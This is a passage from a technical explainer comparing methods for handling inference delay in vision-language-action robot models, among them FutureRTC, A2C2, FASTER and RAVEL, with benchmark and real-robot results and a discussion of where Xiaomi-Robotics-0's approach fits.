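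VLASH updates the robot's state but not the picture. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each matters by giving models the true future state, the true future picture, or both, which is possible in a simulator. The table shows success on LIBERO at a delay of five steps when the robot performs every chunk from its first action.

| What the model receives | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
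|---|---|---|
| Old picture, old state | 46.9% | 26.1% |
| Old picture, future state | 47.2% | 44.6% |
| Future picture, old state | 96.3% | 61.7% |
| Future picture, future state | 96.6% | 77.6% |

The future state alone hardly helped π0.5, which receives its state as text within the instruction. This result doesn't test VLASH, because neither model had VLASH's special training and because Tang and colleagues changed π0.5 to receive the state as numbers in their real-robot tests.

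The first row makes an old picture look more harmful than it is, because a robot that starts an outdated chunk from the beginning also repeats motions it has already made. When π0.5 skipped the outdated actions, as the naive method does, it succeeded 89.5% of the time. Perfect knowledge of the future would therefore add only about seven percentage points at a delay of five steps, compared with 28 at a delay of 20.

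FutureRTC tries to supply this knowledge with two small networks. The first corrects the predicted state for the difference between what the robot's software commands and what the arm does, for example if the gripper usually reaches 10.5 centimetres when the target is 10.6. The second predicts the picture by changing the features that the VLA's vision encoder computes from the old picture, rather than by generating a new image. It uses the committed actions to estimate how the arm will move across the picture, then shifts the arm's features to match, keeps the features of the still background, and fills in features for whatever the arm has uncovered. The VLA then plans from the predicted features and state as if there were no delay.

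The VLA needs no retraining, and the two networks add 3.6 milliseconds to π0.5's 98.8. On LIBERO, π0.5 with FutureRTC succeeded 94.2% of the time at a delay of five steps and 88.5% at 20. The other methods tested, including RTC, training-time RTC and VLASH, reached 88% to 91% at five steps and 68% to 75% at 20. FutureRTC also had the highest success rates on a real two-armed robot that stacked plates, folded towels and hung up cups, with a total delay of 170 milliseconds and 20 trials per task.

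These conditions were favourable because the robot caused almost all the movement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle when things move independently of the robot. If somebody knocks the bar during the computation, the predicted picture will still show it in its old place.

### Correcting every action

A robot can respond to the knocked bar only if something processes a newer picture. A2C2, the method proposed in *Leave No Observation Behind*, adds a small network that runs at every control step while the large model works on the next chunk. As Agouzoul describes it, this network receives the latest picture, the action planned for this step, the action's place in the chunk, the instruction and some of the large model's internal features. It outputs a correction:

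performed action = planned action + correction

If the plan calls for a height of 10.8 centimetres and the bar has just moved up, the correction might be +0.3, and the gripper goes to 11.1. The action's place in the chunk shows how old the plan is, so the network can learn to make larger corrections towards the end of the chunk. The network trains on the large model's planned actions, paired with what the demonstrators did, and the large model stays unchanged.

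In Agouzoul's version for SmolVLA, the correcting network has 32 million parameters and runs in 7.3 milliseconds on an RTX 3090, well within one of Xiaomi's control steps. If something changes just after the camera takes a picture, the change appears in the next picture, 33 milliseconds later, and the corrected action can begin at the following step. The robot would therefore start to respond within 67 milliseconds, ignoring delays in the camera and the arm. With Xiaomi's rule and a computation every 15 steps, it could take 600 milliseconds to start responding.

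A small network limits how good the response can be. Raising the gripper a little is a simple correction, but noticing that the robot has caught two layers of towel and letting go to grasp again takes a new plan, which probably still has to come from the large model.

### Finishing the nearest actions first

Flow matching normally finishes all the actions in a chunk at the same time, although the robot needs only the first right away. FASTER, from Lu and colleagues, finishes the next action after a single flow-matching step and the others progressively later. It sends each action to the robot as soon as that action is ready.

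A single step can produce the average of several good actions, which is why the gripper headed into the bar. Lu and colleagues argue that this risk is small for the nearest actions, because the current picture and the prefix largely determine them. In π0.5, they found that roughly the first ten actions moved from noise to their final values along much straighter paths than later ones, so fewer steps should be enough for them.

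A formula sets the point at which each action is finished. Applied to Xiaomi's model, with five steps, 30 actions and a prefix of three, it would give this schedule:

| Flow-matching step | New actions finished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 6 to 11 |
| 4 | 12 to 19 |
| 5 | 20 to 29 |

A robot that starts a computation every 15 steps performs actions 3 to 17, so the software could leave out the fifth step altogether.

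The large network limits the gain because it still has to process the images first. On an RTX 4090, FASTER cut the time to π0.5's first action from 80.0 to 62.1 milliseconds. For X-VLA, a model whose action network takes up more of the total time, it cut the time from 113.7 to 44.8 milliseconds. If Xiaomi's model spends about 60 of its 80 milliseconds on the images, as estimated earlier, each flow-matching step takes about 4 milliseconds, and the first action would be ready after 64. That would be just short enough to reduce the delay from three control steps to two, but it would leave less than 3 milliseconds for everything outside the model.

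The model has to learn the new schedule, and Lu and colleagues use it for only half of the training examples. When they used it for every example, X-VLA completed an average of 3.11 instructions in a row on the CALVIN benchmark, compared with 4.09 when they used it for half and 4.15 for the original model.

FASTER was tested on table tennis, where saving 18 milliseconds can decide whether the racket meets the ball. The robot scored 1 for a strong return and 0.5 for a weak one. Over 15 trials on the RTX 4090, FASTER averaged 0.80, training-time RTC 0.53, the naive method 0.20 and synchronous execution 0. The differences were much smaller for folding a towel, where saving 18 milliseconds matters little. FASTER scored 0.96 and took 20.5 seconds, while training-time RTC scored 0.89 and took 20.7 seconds, with only ten trials each.

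### A plan without separate chunks

*RAVEL* (Chen, Yu et al., 2026) removes the switch between chunks. It keeps a rolling buffer of future actions, in which the next action is almost finished and the last is still pure noise. At each update, the action network runs once and brings every action one step closer to completion. The robot performs the action that is now finished, the others move up a place, and new noise fills the last place.

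With a buffer of five actions, one update looks like this (RAVEL uses ten places):

| | Next action | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow time *τ* before the update | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Flow time *τ* after the update | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The actions aren't divided into separate chunks, so there is no boundary where two plans can conflict. A new picture can change every action in the buffer, but it has little effect on the next one, which is almost finished.

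The large network runs separately and updates its reading of the images whenever it can. Meanwhile, the action network uses the latest available reading and its age. In a simulation where objects kept moving during the computation, RAVEL succeeded 44.9% of the time, but only 16.7% when the software treated each new reading as current, ignoring the time it had taken to compute. An optional small image network can also pass the newest picture straight to the action network, which raised success from 44.1% to 46.9% in the full set of 1,800 trials.

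On a real robot, Chen and colleagues compared five ways of running π0.5, with 20 trials per task:

| Method | Table tennis balls returned | Cubes grasped from a moving belt | Typical age of the picture (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0 | 0 | 309 |
| Naive asynchronous | 1 | 4 | 236 |
| Original RTC | 0 | 0 | 465 |
| VLASH | 5 | 18 | 244 |
| RAVEL | 15 | 19 | 118 |

VLASH did nearly as well as RAVEL on the belt, though its pictures were twice as old. A cube on a belt moves at a constant speed, so a model can learn to predict where it will be a quarter of a second later, which is much harder with a ball in flight.

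When the robot only had to pick up a tennis ball and put it in a basket, RAVEL and the naive method each succeeded in 45% of trials, and the other two methods in 40%. RAVEL's motion was the smoothest, with a jerk of 1,800 millimetres per second cubed, compared with 3,208 for the naive method.

In simulation, Chen and colleagues also varied the age of the picture and the interval between updates separately. The robot succeeded 46.9% of the time when the picture was two control steps old and the large network updated its reading every two steps. Success fell to 31.1% with pictures eight steps (320 milliseconds) old, and to 38.2% with updates every eight steps. A Xiaomi robot that takes a picture every 15 steps would go 500 milliseconds without an update, longer than any interval in the test. That gap would matter less for Lego and towels, which mostly stay where the robot leaves them.

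### Four methods on the same simulated tasks

All the results above come from researchers testing their own method against others. Agouzoul instead compared four methods that he had not proposed: the original RTC, training-time RTC, VLASH and A2C2. He put them in a shared codebase and tested them at delays of up to 20 steps.

On the fast physics tasks in Kinetix, A2C2 did best at nearly every delay. Training-time RTC matched the original RTC at delays of zero and one, and did better at longer ones. With chunks of 30 actions, the length Xiaomi uses, A2C2 again came first, followed by VLASH and training-time RTC. At long delays, the original RTC was barely better than the naive method.

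VLASH's performance depended on the range of delays it was trained on. A version trained on delays of up to 15 steps did better at long delays than one trained on up to four, but its success rate at short delays was nearly 10 percentage points lower. Training-time RTC performed about the same whichever range Agouzoul chose, so Xiaomi probably lost little by training on delays of up to six steps when it needed three.

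The results were quite different on LIBERO, with SmolVLA and chunks of 50 actions. The next table compares approximate success rates from Agouzoul's test with those of Jiang and colleagues, who ran the same model on the same tasks for *FutureRTC*.

| Method | Agouzoul, no delay | Agouzoul, 20 steps | Jiang and colleagues, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive asynchronous | 61% | 10–12% | 56% |
| Original RTC | 75% | 20% | 59% |
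| Training-time RTC | 60% | 25% | 59% |
| VLASH | 57–61% | 56% | 62% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% | not tested |

(Training-time RTC is the version that Agouzoul trained for delays of up to eight steps. A version trained for up to four did slightly better at 20, with 33%.)

VLASH had an unfair advantage in Agouzoul's test. LIBERO's actions are speeds and its states are positions, so the software couldn't predict the future state by simply adding the committed actions to the current one. Agouzoul followed the code from Tang and colleagues and used the true future states instead, which a real robot would not have. He describes the VLASH results as an upper bound.

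Training-time RTC, the method on which Xiaomi's is based, fell from 60% to 25% in Agouzoul's test but still reached 59% in the test by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues favouring their own method can't explain the difference, since even the naive method did far better in their test. A likely reason is that Agouzoul's simulated robot performed 50 actions from each picture, while theirs performed 25, so his acted on much older pictures towards the end of each chunk. A real robot couldn't follow his schedule, because after performing all 50 actions in a chunk it would have none left to perform while computing the next. The steep fall is therefore weak evidence about how the method would perform on a robot that takes a new picture every half second.

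A2C2's robustness requires extra computation. Fifty corrections per chunk raised total arithmetic by 75%, compared with 20% for the original RTC. But each correction is short and runs between control steps, so the extra work doesn't delay the next chunk if the hardware can run both networks at the same time.

### Picking cubes from a moving belt

Simulated delays leave out much of what happens on a real robot. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a real arm pick a red cube from among three cubes on a conveyor belt moving at 2.5 or 5 centimetres a second, then put it in a bowl. They ran π0.5 with their own versions of several methods, including RTC and FASTER.

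In synchronous execution, the cube keeps moving each time the robot pauses to compute its next chunk. When the robot performed ten actions from each chunk, synchronous execution succeeded in 20% of 20 trials and the asynchronous methods in 60% to 75%. If two methods were equally good, a gap as large as that between 20% and 60% would appear only about 2% of the time, so the asynchronous methods' advantage is probably real.

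Li and colleagues conclude that smooth transitions matter more than a fast first action. ABPolicy performed best. It describes the motion as a smooth curve and adjusts the start of each new curve to fit the latest movements. RTC did about as well as FASTER, even though RTC's first action took about 0.33 seconds to arrive and FASTER's took 0.1 in a separate test with stationary objects. The comparison doesn't fully separate speed from smoothness, because the version of FASTER they tested also used an action prefix to join its chunks.

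Making the arm move faster had a larger effect than most switches between methods. On the fast belt, performing 30 actions a second instead of 20 raised ABPolicy's successes from 2 to 14 out of 15 and FASTER's from 0 to 5.

Taking pictures more often didn't always help. A version of π0.5 trained on the task for 1,000 steps did best with a new chunk every 5 actions, succeeding in 71% of 45 trials. A version trained for 5,000 steps did best with a new chunk every 15 actions, succeeding in 67%. The 5,000-step version had learned to move very little at the start of each chunk. If it planned again too soon, the picture had barely changed, so it kept planning slow starts and the robot barely moved. A prefix might prevent this, because the new chunk would continue a motion already under way.

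They also tried to choose the interval automatically, planning again sooner when the model's candidate plans disagreed. This never beat the best fixed interval. Generating the candidates doubled the time to the first action, from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds, and disagreement was a poor signal of when to plan again. The candidates can agree even when the cube is about to move out of reach, and they can disagree because two plans are equally good, in which case a new picture won't help the model choose.

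In simulation, chunks of about one second worked best, which meant 25 actions in a test with 25 control steps a second and 30 actions in a test with 30 steps a second. With longer chunks, the robot kept following plans made before the object moved.

A method's rank in one laboratory is a poor guide to its rank in another. RTC grasped none of the 20 cubes on Chen and colleagues' belt, but did about as well as FASTER on this one. The two tests used different belts, arms, training data and software. Chen and colleagues also ran FASTER and VLASH on a small model for moving objects, where FASTER scored 24% and VLASH 19%, compared with 26% for synchronous execution. They suggest that these methods may not suit a model whose actions are relative to the robot's position.

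### Where Xiaomi's method fits

None of these comparisons includes Xiaomi's version of training-time RTC. Lu and colleagues mention *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* as one of the methods that give the committed actions to the model, but don't test it. Comparing it with the alternatives therefore has to rely on its settings and the results for similar methods.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0's delay of three steps is short enough that the choice of method may matter little for slow tasks. On LIBERO with π0.5, the naive method, both versions of RTC and VLASH were all within two percentage points of each other at a delay of five steps. The methods differed more on Kinetix, where the tasks are faster. Lu and colleagues tested it at a delay of four steps with chunks of eight actions, and the solve rate was 49% for the naive method, 61% for the original RTC, 73% for training-time RTC and 81% for VLASH. The delay took up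 half of each chunk, compared with a tenth of Xiaomi's. Folding a towel is closer to LIBERO in both speed and the share of the chunk taken up by the delay, but the choice would matter more if Xiaomi ran its robot at three times the speed, or on a graphics card slow enough to make the delay ten steps.

Xiaomi's chunks last one second, the length that worked best for Li and colleagues. Their result is only mild support for this choice, because they used a different model and tested it on simulated moving objects.

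The copying that Xiaomi tries to prevent isn't one of the three faults that Agouzoul lists, and a score on Kinetix or LIBERO doesn't reveal it. If copying is the main reason that Xiaomi's robot kept flinging the same towel, a faster first action wouldn't have helped.

Some of the alternatives could work alongside Xiaomi's method. FASTER already uses a prefix in the same way, so Xiaomi could adopt FASTER's schedule by retraining the DiT. RAVEL would replace much more of the method, because its rolling buffer has no prefix and Xiaomi's mask and shifted position numbers would no longer be needed.

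A2C2 would be the most useful addition for the Lego task, where Xiaomi blames imprecise grasps for the lost bricks. A small network could use the latest wrist-camera images to correct the gripper's course while the large model computes, and the large model would not have to change.
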